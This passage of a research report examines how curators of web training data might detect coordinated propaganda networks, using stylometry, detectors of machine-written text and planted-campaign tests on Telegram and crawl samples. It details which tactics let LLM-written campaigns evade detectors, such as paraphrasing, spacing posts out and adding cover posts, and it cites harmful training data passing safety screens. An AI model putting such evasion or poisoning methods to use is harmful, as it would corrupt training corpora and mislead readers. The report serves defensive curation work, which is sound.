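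The method can also trace state media stories into comments. *Happenstance* (2022), by the same three researchers, matched sentences from Russian state media with Reddit comments about the war in Ukraine. Its clustering algorithm leaves out sentences that don't clearly belong to any group. This is useful for finding planted comments, although a match can't show whether the commenter works for a campaign or merely agrees with it.

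Chance similarity may also be rising because so many people now write with the same few language models. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared English pages that first appeared between 2022 and 2025. The average similarity in meaning was 0.0701 among pages that a detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted, 33% higher than the 0.0526 among the others. Both averages are far below any threshold for a match, so the effect on false matches could be larger or smaller than 33%. A curator should still estimate chance similarity from recent pages, not from a crawl that predates ChatGPT.

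### Recognising a writer

Stylometry measures writing habits that persist when the subject changes. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) distinguishes authorship attribution, which picks the writer of a text from a list of candidates, from authorship verification, which tests whether a particular person wrote it. In a famous case of attribution, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*.

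Some methods count function words, such as "the", "of" and "upon", which carry little meaning and occur in texts on every subject. Others count character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters, spaces and punctuation, and so also detect spelling and typing habits. Many newer methods train a neural network to convert texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have the same author. A curator would mostly need verification, which tests whether two texts have the same author, because there is no list of candidate authors for a covert network.

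Accuracy depends on how much text is available and how many people could have written it. The first two rows below come from *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014), which measured how closely function words follow one another. The others come from studies surveyed in *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023, revised 2026).

| Candidate authors | Text available | Correct author named |
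|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 words by each candidate | 98.8% |
| 10 | 100,000 words by each candidate | 94.5% |
| 50 | A few thousand words by each candidate | Over 90% |
| 100,000 | Three blog posts to identify | 20% |

The methods and texts differ between rows, so the table shows only a general pattern. A method that picks the right blogger out of 100,000 in one case in five is impressive, but an investigator who relied on it would usually accuse the wrong person.

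A change of subject can reduce accuracy more than a shortage of text can. Wang describes an experiment by Bischoff and colleagues with writers of fan fiction, in which a method based on three-character sequences identified every author correctly. Accuracy fell to 44.6% when the researchers tested it on stories set in fictional worlds absent from its training examples for those authors, because it had partly learned to recognise the worlds. In another study, Wegmann and colleagues trained a model to tell whether two Reddit posts had the same author. Its AUC was 0.79 when the posts by different authors came from anywhere on Reddit, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The second test is closer to a curator's task, because propaganda sites and honest ones cover the same subjects, such as a war.

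Choosing measures that don't depend on topic helps. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. When a program used only 22 topic-neutral measures, it could no longer tell the two topics apart, but its accuracy in telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%. The study had only two candidate authors, and a web crawl contains far more.

The impostors method is more promising for detecting coordination. It tests whether two texts are more similar to each other than either is to a background collection of texts by other people. This collection serves the same purpose as a null model. It has to cover the same subjects as the two texts, or the test will detect a shared topic instead of shared authorship.

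Even a good verifier would produce many false matches if it compared every pair of sites. A thousand sites form 499,500 pairs, and a network of forty sites accounts for only 780 of them. If the verifier wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated pairs, it would return nearly 5,000 false matches.

### Editors, translators and chatbots

Stylometry works best on text that one person wrote and that was left unedited. A propaganda network's text may not meet this condition, because staff may share the writing and an editor may impose a house style. Wang notes that correction and extensive rewriting affect the evidence differently, whether a person or a language model does the editing.

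Some of an author's style can survive translation. Bogdanova and Lazaridou tested six nineteenth-century authors whose works existed in English and Spanish. Their best method, trained on the English texts, correctly attributed 88% of the Spanish texts after machine translation, compared with 93% to 95% when they trained and tested in the same language. In a study by Mikros and Boumparis, however, accuracy fell from 35% on Greek texts to 1% on English machine translations. Rybicki found that a standard measure applied to translated literature usually identifies the original author rather than the translator.

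This is discouraging for anyone investigating the Pravda network. Any style that survives in its translated articles comes from the journalists who wrote the originals, and they may have no connection with the network's operators.

Language models have recognisable habits, so two unconnected sites that use the same chatbot may look like the work of one writer. A single operator can also ask a chatbot for forty different styles, which may make its sites look unconnected. It's unclear how much chatbots have made unconnected sites more alike. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample of pages and how similar the pages were in style, but they had only 33 monthly samples and could have missed a moderate effect.

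### Linking sock puppets

The closest precedent for using style to detect coordination is detecting sock puppets, multiple accounts that one person secretly runs. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) collected 305 cases that Wikipedia's administrators had confirmed and 318 for comparison. In one example, an editor and their alleged second account both left out the space after a full stop. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) cites a classifier that used 239 features of Wikipedia comments to detect sock puppets with 68% accuracy. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) notes that researchers have also used style to link accounts on different platforms, including dark-web forums.

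Short texts are the main difficulty. Texts in the Wikipedia collection averaged 529 characters, or about 90 words, and the comments that Graf and colleagues planted were less than half as long. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) points out that some attribution methods need more text per author than a sock puppet writes. Combining many short texts by one author would help, but a curator can't do this for planted comments without knowing which ones share an author.

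Stylometry is more promising for longer official texts. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) examined formal reports by the Hungarian ombudsman's office. Each report names the staff member who drafted it, so the researchers could check their results. They concluded that stylometry is useful for political texts, even though these texts are messy. A similar analysis might help group a campaign's longer original articles.

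Running such methods across a whole crawl would also link pseudonymous bloggers, whistleblowers and dissidents to their other writing. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* calls this a genuine threat to privacy. A curator can reduce the harm by comparing styles only among sites that other evidence has already connected.

### How much of the web is machine-written

A detector of machine-written text answers a different question from stylometry, because it tests whether a language model produced a text, whoever asked for it. Estimates of how much of the web this applies to vary widely:

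| Source | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages that a detector flagged, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
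| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written prose, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) both sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector, yet their figures for English differ by a factor of three. Bestvater and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, simply counted the pages the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for false positives and false negatives, and left out pages with little text. They also appear to have set the detector to flag pages more readily. It flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written, compared with about 1% of the .com pages in Pew's early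 samples.

The correction removes these false alarms from the total, but the estimate then depends on assumptions about the detector's errors. A second detector, Binoculars, was of little use for checking the first because it performed close to chance on the crawled pages. Individual flags are even less reliable than the totals. For example, the main detector flagged 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language.

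He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, got much better results from Binoculars by judging whole sites. They kept only pages with enough continuous prose and combined the scores of 15 pages from each site. On sites from 2014, which language models can't have written, the false alarm rate was 0.12%. But the method fails on text from the newest models, so their 20.9% is a lower bound. It missed all 67 sites that the researchers generated with the website builder Wix in September 2026. A commercial detector identified every one, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

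### Why machine authorship is weak evidence of a campaign

Most of these sites seem to exist to make money. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had used a language model to fill their pages.

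Many honest pages are also machine-written, which limits how much even a perfect detector of machine-written text could help identify campaign pages. If one page in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and all campaign pages and 24% of other pages are machine-written, a positive result raises the probability that a page belongs to the campaign about fourfold, from one in 1,000 to about one in 240. Deleting every flagged page would remove the campaign but also nearly a quarter of honest pages.

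The evidence is weaker still on the kinds of sites a covert network is likely to use. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected domains, which include most small and local sites, but on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A new, obscure English-language site with machine-written articles therefore resembles many innocent sites.

A switch to machine writing on an established site is also weak evidence that the site has changed hands. In a study of 34,172 sites, He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release and found a marked shift towards machine-like text on 14% of the sites. One of these, a site about employee benefits, kept the same author name and subjects throughout.

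A campaign can also operate without language models. Government offices supplied the scripted articles in Chinese newspapers, and a network that republishes existing articles needs no new text. Malkamäki and colleagues similarly distinguish automated accounts, which concern who the actors are, from coordination, which concerns how they interact.

He and Govindan looked for common owners using advertising identifiers and shared source code instead of the text. The largest group with a shared advertising identifier had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home decoration. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 sites ran on identical code and linked to customers of a Russian service that sells links to improve search rankings. These groups are coordinated and deceptive, but they appear to be commercial. In 24 of the 85 groups that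 shared an advertising or affiliate identifier, some sites were mostly machine-written and others were not. A curator who removed machine-written sites before looking for networks would break up these mixed groups and lose some of the evidence that connects them.

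## Testing detectors on campaigns written by language models

An operator who once had to copy one article onto forty sites can now ask a language model for forty different versions. Twitter's archives of past campaigns are too old to show how well detectors identify campaigns like this, but researchers can write a harmless campaign themselves, add it to real data and check whether a detector finds it.

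In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran a test of this kind with Telegram channels. A Telegram channel is more like a small news site than a Twitter account is, because its owner publishes to subscribers who mostly read. No comparable test on websites appears to exist.

### The Telegram experiment

The researchers collected all of the roughly 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025. Most were in English or Russian, and a fifth concerned Israel's conflicts with Gaza and with Iran.

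The researchers then added campaigns made up of invented channels. As cover, an open language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel about that day's news, in the style of a real channel. Among these, each channel published either one or four posts a day pushing the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some named invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, while others were vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers kept the campaigns in their own data files and posted nothing to Telegram.

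The 20 campaigns differed in wording, timing, size and volume. Depending on the campaign, the channels copied the claim, paraphrased it, split it between Russian and English, or each restated it in a borrowed writing style. They posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours, in groups of 5, 10 or 20, with or without a shared link. Some campaigns ran in two calm weeks of July and others during the war in June, when real channels were busiest. The researchers generated each campaign three times with new text and averaged the results.

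They tested five detectors, each of which looked for one kind of similarity between channels:

- the same text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute periods, more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar words and word pairs within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours, using embeddings that work across languages

For the detectors that match posts, the strength of the tie between two channels is

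w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. The division is essential because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. Without it, large news channels ranked above the campaign.

The table gives the AUC for ten of the campaigns. Unless the table shows otherwise, each campaign had ten channels and four campaign posts per channel per day.

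| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, with only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
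| Russian and English, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, in wartime | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Vague claim, paraphrased, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claim in borrowed voices, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Matching identical text worked perfectly on copied posts, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel used its own wording. Matching post times gave an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 for campaigns that posted within five minutes, and 0.42 to 0.54 for those that spread their posts over six hours. Matching shared links helped only if the campaign used links. An operator with a language model can avoid all three detectors with almost no effort. Some AUCs are below 0.5, meaning the campaign usually ranked lower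 than ordinary channels, probably because real news channels sometimes post the same agency text.

Matching similar words worked better, partly because paraphrasing leaves unusual names unchanged. It did worse when the claim had no distinctive name, when the campaign was small, and when the war filled every channel with similar news.

Comparing channels by the meaning of their posts separated campaign channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly in all 18 campaigns with four posts a day, including those in two languages. In each case, if the campaign had n channels, at least 87% of the n highest-scoring channels belonged to it.

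### How a good AUC can produce a useless shortlist

Detection AUC was still 0.94 and 0.87 for the two quiet campaigns, in which each channel posted once a day. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found an average of one campaign channel in the paraphrased campaign. In the campaign with borrowed voices, only one of the 30 top-ten places across the three versions went to a campaign channel.

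Both results can be true because AUC counts every ordinary channel, and most of them are easy to outrank. An AUC of 0.94 means campaign channels rank, on average, above 94% of the ordinary ones. The remaining 6% of the 195 ordinary channels is about 12, enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 remain. The problem grows with the number of ordinary sources, since 6% of 100,000 websites would be 6,000.

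The scoring formula shows why volume mattered so much. Suppose each campaign post matches exactly one post on every other campaign channel, and there are no other matches. If a channel publishes 14 posts a day and four are campaign posts, each of its ties is 4/14, or 0.29, and five ties give it a score of 1.4. If it publishes 11 and only one is a campaign post, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In a week of real data with no campaign, the median channel scored 0.14 and a tenth of channels scored above 0.44. The quiet campaign's channels therefore look about as coordinated as the most repetitive tenth of ordinary channels.

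This suggests that, for websites, the share of a site's output devoted to the campaign matters more than the number of campaign articles. A site that publishes one propaganda article for every ten about local sport would be hard to find, even with hundreds of propaganda articles. The formula counts only five ties, so for a site in a network of forty, it ignores ties to the other 34. Counting more ties, or testing the group as a whole, might recover some quiet networks, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't try either.

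Lowering the threshold catches more of a quiet campaign but also flags many ordinary channels. At the threshold that caught eight of the ten channels with borrowed voices, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32. It flagged 30% of channels offering "alternative" geopolitical commentary and 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence, compared with 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The word-based detector had a different bias. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

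Some of these groups are too small for precise rates, but the pattern has a plausible cause. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that channels were most easily mistaken for a campaign when they relayed the same news agencies or repeated one another. On the web, small local papers that depend on one news agency could be mistaken for a campaign in the same way.

### When a model also writes the background

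The researchers also built a simulation of the Telegram channels. The same model ran 100 of them, using each channel's posts from March to May as a guide, while 20 state media and official channels replayed their real messages. In each simulated hour, the model read recent messages on behalf of a channel and chose what to write or forward. Every detector failed on campaigns added to this simulation. The meaning-based detector had perfectly identified a paraphrased campaign with four posts a day in real data, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant flagging more than half of the 120 ordinary ones.

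One reason is that the campaign's channels published more ordinary posts as cover, an average of 45.5 a day instead of ten. Only 8% of their posts carried the claim, about the same share as in the quiet campaigns. By the same rough calculation as before, each channel would score about 0.40, which would still be fairly high among real channels. But the median ordinary channel scored 6.1 in the simulation, compared with 0.14 in reality. By this measure, the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, which probably explains most of the failure.

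Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns may become harder to find as people write more of their posts with language models. According to Visokay and colleagues, the share of crawled web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

But the factor of 40 is a poor forecast for the web. A single model wrote all the simulated posts, in response to the same few official channels. It also wrote about the conflict too often. In a trial of the configuration used for the campaign tests, 40% of the simulated posts were about the conflict, compared with 19% of the real ones. Website owners use different models, write about subjects as different as plumbing and holidays, and don't all work from the same twelve messages.

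Research is mixed on whether AI makes people's work more alike. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written web pages were more similar in meaning. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that in code submitted to Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests, wording and syntax became more alike after AI tools spread, while a measure based on meaning stayed flat. If prose behaved the same way, detectors that compare words would lose more accuracy than those that compare meaning. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that machine imitation can make news more varied in meaning.

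A detector may also flag ordinary channels that only repeat a campaign's claims, and this problem doesn't depend on the background. In some runs of the simulation, ordinary channels followed the campaign's channels. They rarely or never forwarded its posts, but between 10 and 15 of them in each run restated its claims in their own words. With the paraphrased campaign, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that restated its claims, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. An honest newspaper that repeats a false story could likewise look like part of the network that planted it.

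### Agents that coordinate without a script

In the Telegram tests, the researchers decided what each channel would say and when. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) let the language model make more of these decisions in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network with 50 agents, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

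The campaign agents worked under three arrangements: they knew only their common goal, they also knew who their teammates were, or they met every five rounds to review results and agree on a strategy. The average similarity in meaning between their posts was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary agents. The share of their reposts that came from one another rose from 82% to 96% when they knew their teammates, and meetings did not increase it further.

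Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate almost as well by knowing their teammates as by planning together, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main text says that the agents received no coordination guidelines, yet according to the appendix, the prompt that names their teammates adds "explicit instructions for coordination". The study also ran each arrangement only three times, and ten agents have so few possible ties that the differences between arrangements disappear as more ties form.

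The result for agents that knew only their goal may be more useful to a curator. Their posts were already very similar, so if an operator gives forty sites the same brief but no common script, the campaign may still be detectable. But Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector, and their campaign agents didn't write unrelated cover posts, which would have diluted the similarity.

The ordinary agents' posts in this simulation were also all machine-written, yet the campaign's posts were much more alike than theirs. This contrasts with the Telegram simulation and suggests that machine writing alone doesn't hide a campaign. It may matter more whether the ordinary authors have different interests and read different things.

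### Machine-written campaigns in the wild

Real operators have been less careful than the tests assume. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that praised members of the second Trump administration in replies to other people's posts. Alethea has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for detecting such networks, and it did not identify the operator. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts while Alethea was investigating.

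The replies varied in wording and contained no links, so two of the five Telegram detectors would have had little evidence to use. Alethea says the variation made it harder for its own software to detect the wider network. The accounts showed other signs of coordination. Most were created in a few same-day batches, and some shared a profile picture. They posted mainly on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time. One posted what appeared to be a chatbot's error message, which Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

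The network published about 390 posts a day, or roughly one per account. Accounts in the quiet Telegram campaigns published campaign posts at the same rate, but the accounts in this network seem to have published little else. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Epstein files, some of the network's accounts defended the decision and others attacked it. Alethea suggests that the model was following the wider online discussion. A detector that requires members of a campaign to take the same side would have split this network in two.

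An earlier network, known as fox8, contained 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested whether such accounts change their habits differently from ordinary users. They turned each account's history into two strings of letters, one for its actions, such as posting or reposting, and one for the contents of its posts, such as links or images. They split the strings into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour and measured how much each session differed from the one before. A classifier then compared each account's pattern of differences with those of labelled accounts.

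The classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on fox8. Two older methods, one comparing reposts and the other comparing posting times, each scored 0.99. So machine-written text didn't hide this network, because its accounts amplified one another in ways that didn't depend on their wording.

The figures for the older methods are probably too high, though. The 1,140 human accounts came from four datasets from about 2017 to 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. People posting at different times from the bots were very unlikely to repost the same messages, and Ariyarathne and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' timelines differ noticeably.

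On 32 other campaigns, most of them older and run partly by people, the classifier averaged 0.88, compared with 0.53 to 0.76 for the three older methods. This comparison also favours the classifier, because for each account tested, it had already been given every other member of the same campaign, with labels. The result therefore measures how well the classifier can complete a list of known members, and a curator looking for an unknown network would have no such list.

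### What carries over to a crawl

The most useful result for a curator is that comparing meaning can find a paraphrased or translated campaign using only public text. The formula for ties can also be applied to a crawl, because it uses only the number of matching documents and the total for each site. Some of the mistakes in the X network have counterparts on websites. Domains registered on the same day resemble accounts created in a batch, and a crawl preserves any chatbot error message that nobody removed. Careless but honest site owners also leave such messages, so finding one would justify little more than a closer look at the site.

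Timing is harder to use with crawled pages. The Telegram detectors that match words and meaning compared only posts within six hours of each other, and dates in a crawl are seldom that precise. Nobody has measured how much a window of a day or more would reduce these detectors' accuracy. Articles are also longer than most Telegram posts, so a campaign could put its claim in only one paragraph of an otherwise ordinary article.

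A crawl is also incomplete. Suppose that two sites each publish 30 campaign articles, each matching one on the other site, and a crawler captures a random tenth of both sites. The chance of capturing both articles in a match is one in a hundred, so the crawl will contain 0.3 matches between the two sites on average. In a network of 40 such sites, most pairs would share no campaign article in the crawl, but the 780 pairs together would still have about 230 matches, which is another reason to combine evidence from the whole group.

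### Planting a campaign in a crawl sample

A curator could measure these effects by repeating the Telegram test offline with websites. They would take a sample of a real crawl, add invented sites that push a fictional claim, and run the whole curation pipeline and the detector on the result. Testing against deliberate evasion is worthwhile because Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

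The curator should add the planted pages as raw HTML, before text extraction, to count how many survive each filter. The planted sites need to resemble the real sites around them. Visokay and colleagues found that the less connected domains, which make up 99% of the web graph, had a median of between 9 and 28 usable pages each, so an invented site with a thousand articles would stand out by its size alone. Several models should write the text, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognise one model's style. As in the Telegram study, the claims should concern invented organisations and the links should point to addresses that can't exist. The curator must also keep the sample out of any real training data.

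Four properties of the campaign seem most worth varying:

| Property | Possible settings | What the curator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Copied, paraphrased, translated, rewritten in each site's own style | Which kinds of text comparison still work |
| Timing | One day, one month, no dates | Whether extracting dates is worth the trouble |
| Volume | 5%, 10% or 30% of each site's pages | How much ordinary content can hide a campaign |
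| Number of domains | 5, 40 or 150 | How large a network must be before the detector finds it |

Testing every combination would take 108 campaigns, or 324 with three versions of each. Starting from one typical campaign and changing a single property at a time would take ten, or 30 with three versions of each, but could miss effects that depend on a combination of two properties. In a separate set, the claim should be planted in comments on real sites from the sample, since those sites have no common owner.

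Choosing the sample is harder than writing the campaign. Visokay and colleagues drew about 20,000 domains from each crawl, taking all of the roughly 900 most central domains and random samples from five less central groups, because a simple random sample would contain hardly any major sites. They then sampled pages within each domain. A curator could choose domains this way but should keep all of their captured pages, because sampling pages loses matches between pages.

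Sampling domains also removes matches, which would make the detector look better than it is. The August 2026 crawl covers 33.1 million registered domains, so a sample of 20,000 contains about one in 1,700. A chain of 100 local newspapers would usually contribute at most one site, so the sample would contain few of the honest networks that cause false alarms. The curator should therefore add some complete honest networks, such as newspaper chains, franchises and the customers of a news agency. Even then, each site would have far fewer chance matches in the sample than in the full crawl.

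The results should include how many of the highest-scoring sites belong to the campaign, and how many ordinary sites the detector flags when it finds 80% of the campaign. These figures should be reported separately for each language and type of site, because the errors on Telegram were so uneven. Even if the detector flagged none of 20,000 randomly chosen ordinary sites, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.015% with 95% confidence, or about 5,000 ordinary sites in the full crawl. Some apparent false alarms may also be real campaigns that nobody has reported, so someone should read the highest-scoring ones.

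The curator could use the same method to test the warning about machine-written text directly, by planting identical campaigns in a crawl from before 2022 and in a recent one and comparing how well the detector finds them. The campaigns' claims would have to avoid current events, which would stand out in the older crawl. Other changes to the web since then could also affect the results, but the comparison would use real web text as the background, rather than one model's imitation of it.

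Planted sites are of little use for testing detectors that rely on signals like shared templates, advertising identifiers or registration dates, because the curator would have to invent these signals and the detector's success would depend on how carelessly the curator chose them. A better test would use real networks that investigators have documented, such as the 193 sites that VIGINUM connected.

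## Deciding what to remove

Suppose that 1,000 of the 93.9 million domains in a web graph belong to coordinated campaigns, and that a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest. These rates are illustrative and fairly generous by the standards of published tests. The detector would flag 800 campaign domains and about 282,000 others, so only 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

High precision in a published test doesn't guarantee high precision on other data, because precision depends on how common the target is. Waissbluth and Farid reported a precision of 97.4%, but 31% of the domains in their data were on the disinformation list. Their figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary domains. With 1,000 targets among 93.9 million domains, the same error rates would produce almost a million false flags and a precision below 0.1%.

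### How to get fewer false flags

A curator can require a second signal to agree with the first, or search a smaller population. The table applies the same illustrative rates to both options:

| Search | Campaign domains flagged | Innocent domains flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 93.9 million domains | 800 | 282,000 | 0.3% |
| Two independent signals, 93.9 million domains | 640 | 845 | 43% |
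| Two signals, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false flags | 640 | 28,000 | 2% |
| One signal, 34.2 million domains | 800 | 103,000 | 0.8% |
| One signal, 100,000 preselected domains, including half of the campaign domains | 400 | 300 | 57% |

A second signal of coordination helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but with websites they rarely are. A web design agency may put the same template, analytics identifier and footer links on all its clients' sites, so three signals would falsely indicate coordination for the same innocent reason. Copied articles and registration times are a better pair because their errors are less likely to share a cause.

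The figure of 34.2 million registered domains comes from Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Searching one crawl instead of the whole graph hardly helps, even if the crawl contains every campaign domain. Preselecting domains that share rare links or passages helps far more, but here it loses half the campaign domains before the detector runs. The 57% is also optimistic, because sites that share rare material resemble one another more than random sites, so the detector would probably flag more than 0.3% of them by mistake.

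Even 282,000 false flags would remove only 0.3% of the domains, a small loss given that developers already discard most of the pages they start with. A curator could reasonably accept these mistakes if they were random, but detectors tend to misjudge particular kinds of site, as they did with the Telegram channels Antonakaki and Ioannidis studied. Those sites may supply much of what a corpus contains about a town, a religion or a language.

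### Honest sources that look coordinated

Seven kinds of honest source are especially likely to cause false flags:

| Source | Why it looks like a campaign | Check that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| News-agency clients | Many papers print one story on the same day | The story credits the agency, and the agency published it |
| Press releases | The same text appears under many mastheads | The release names its sponsor |
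| Mirrors | Whole sites match page for page | The copy names the original, whose owner or licence allows copying |
| Franchise sites | The sites share a template, identifiers and links | The brand's main site lists its branches |
| Legal boilerplate | Thousands of sites share long passages | The match disappears when the curator compares only the main text |
| Template letters in real grassroots campaigns | Many people publish almost the same words | A public page offers the template and names the organiser, and the senders were active before the campaign |
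| Small-language communities | A few sites cite the same sources and share a host | Other sites in the language are just as similar, and a speaker of the language knows the publishers |

Most of these checks test whether the connection between the sites is public, because concealment distinguishes a campaign from an ordinary chain. If 100 sites publish the same agency report, a curator can clear all 100 sites but keep only one copy, because the copies aren't independent.

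Small-language communities are the hardest to clear of suspected coordination. In a language with 200 active sites, most of them may cite the same broadcaster and use the same cheap hosting company. This overlap would look highly unusual under a null model based on English sites, but a null model based on only 200 sites would be unreliable. Review by someone who speaks the language may be the only dependable check, and many developers don't employ such a person.

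Genuine activists coordinate too. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million posts, nearly all from October to December 2023, for accounts with unusually similar reposts, hashtags, links, words or images. They found 541 such accounts in 11 groups. They checked 191 of the groups' most widely amplified posts and found 12 misleading ones, concentrated in three groups. The other groups mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

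This doesn't prove the other eight groups were innocent, because a covert campaign can avoid false statements. But a rule against all coordination would have removed a lot of ordinary activism. A toxicity filter wouldn't have been a useful substitute, since Elmas and colleagues found no correlation between toxic language and misleading claims.

### Who loses text when a filter makes mistakes

No one appears to have measured which groups would lose the most text to a coordination filter. The closest evidence comes from filters for harmful language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They divided the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such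 as African Americans. Four of the filters gave these results:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

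Under each of the study's five harm filters, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of mentions. The two quality classifiers instead removed more mentions of men. Part of the gap under the harm filters comes from subject matter, because the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other removals are harder to defend. The hate-speech list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it probably removed some history and ordinary biography.

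The choice of filter also affects what gets removed. Profanity Check, another common tool, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The study counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so the effect on everyone else may be larger or smaller than it found.

None of these filters used gender or origin as a criterion, but they still removed more text from some groups than from others. A coordination filter could be similarly uneven across languages, regions, religions and political views.

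### What to do with a flagged group

A curator has several options besides deleting a site:

| Action | Cost if the sites are honest | Cost if they are a campaign | Undoing it before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the domain | The corpus loses everything on the site, including unrelated articles | Copies on unlisted sites remain | Possible if the curator kept the pages or can extract them from the crawl again |
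| Keep one copy per cluster | Small, mostly local changes to shared articles | One copy of each article remains, and so do paraphrases | Possible only with a saved list of the copies |
| Cap the cluster's share of tokens | The model sees the sites' articles less often | Text up to the cap remains | Easy, since the cap is one number |
| Label the source | No lost text, but later users may trust a wrong label | All the text remains unless somebody acts on the label | Easy if the label is separate from the text |
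| Send to human review | Labour and delay | The text remains if a reviewer wrongly clears it | Nothing to undo until the reviewer decides |

Once training starts, correcting any of these decisions means training again, or waiting for the next model.

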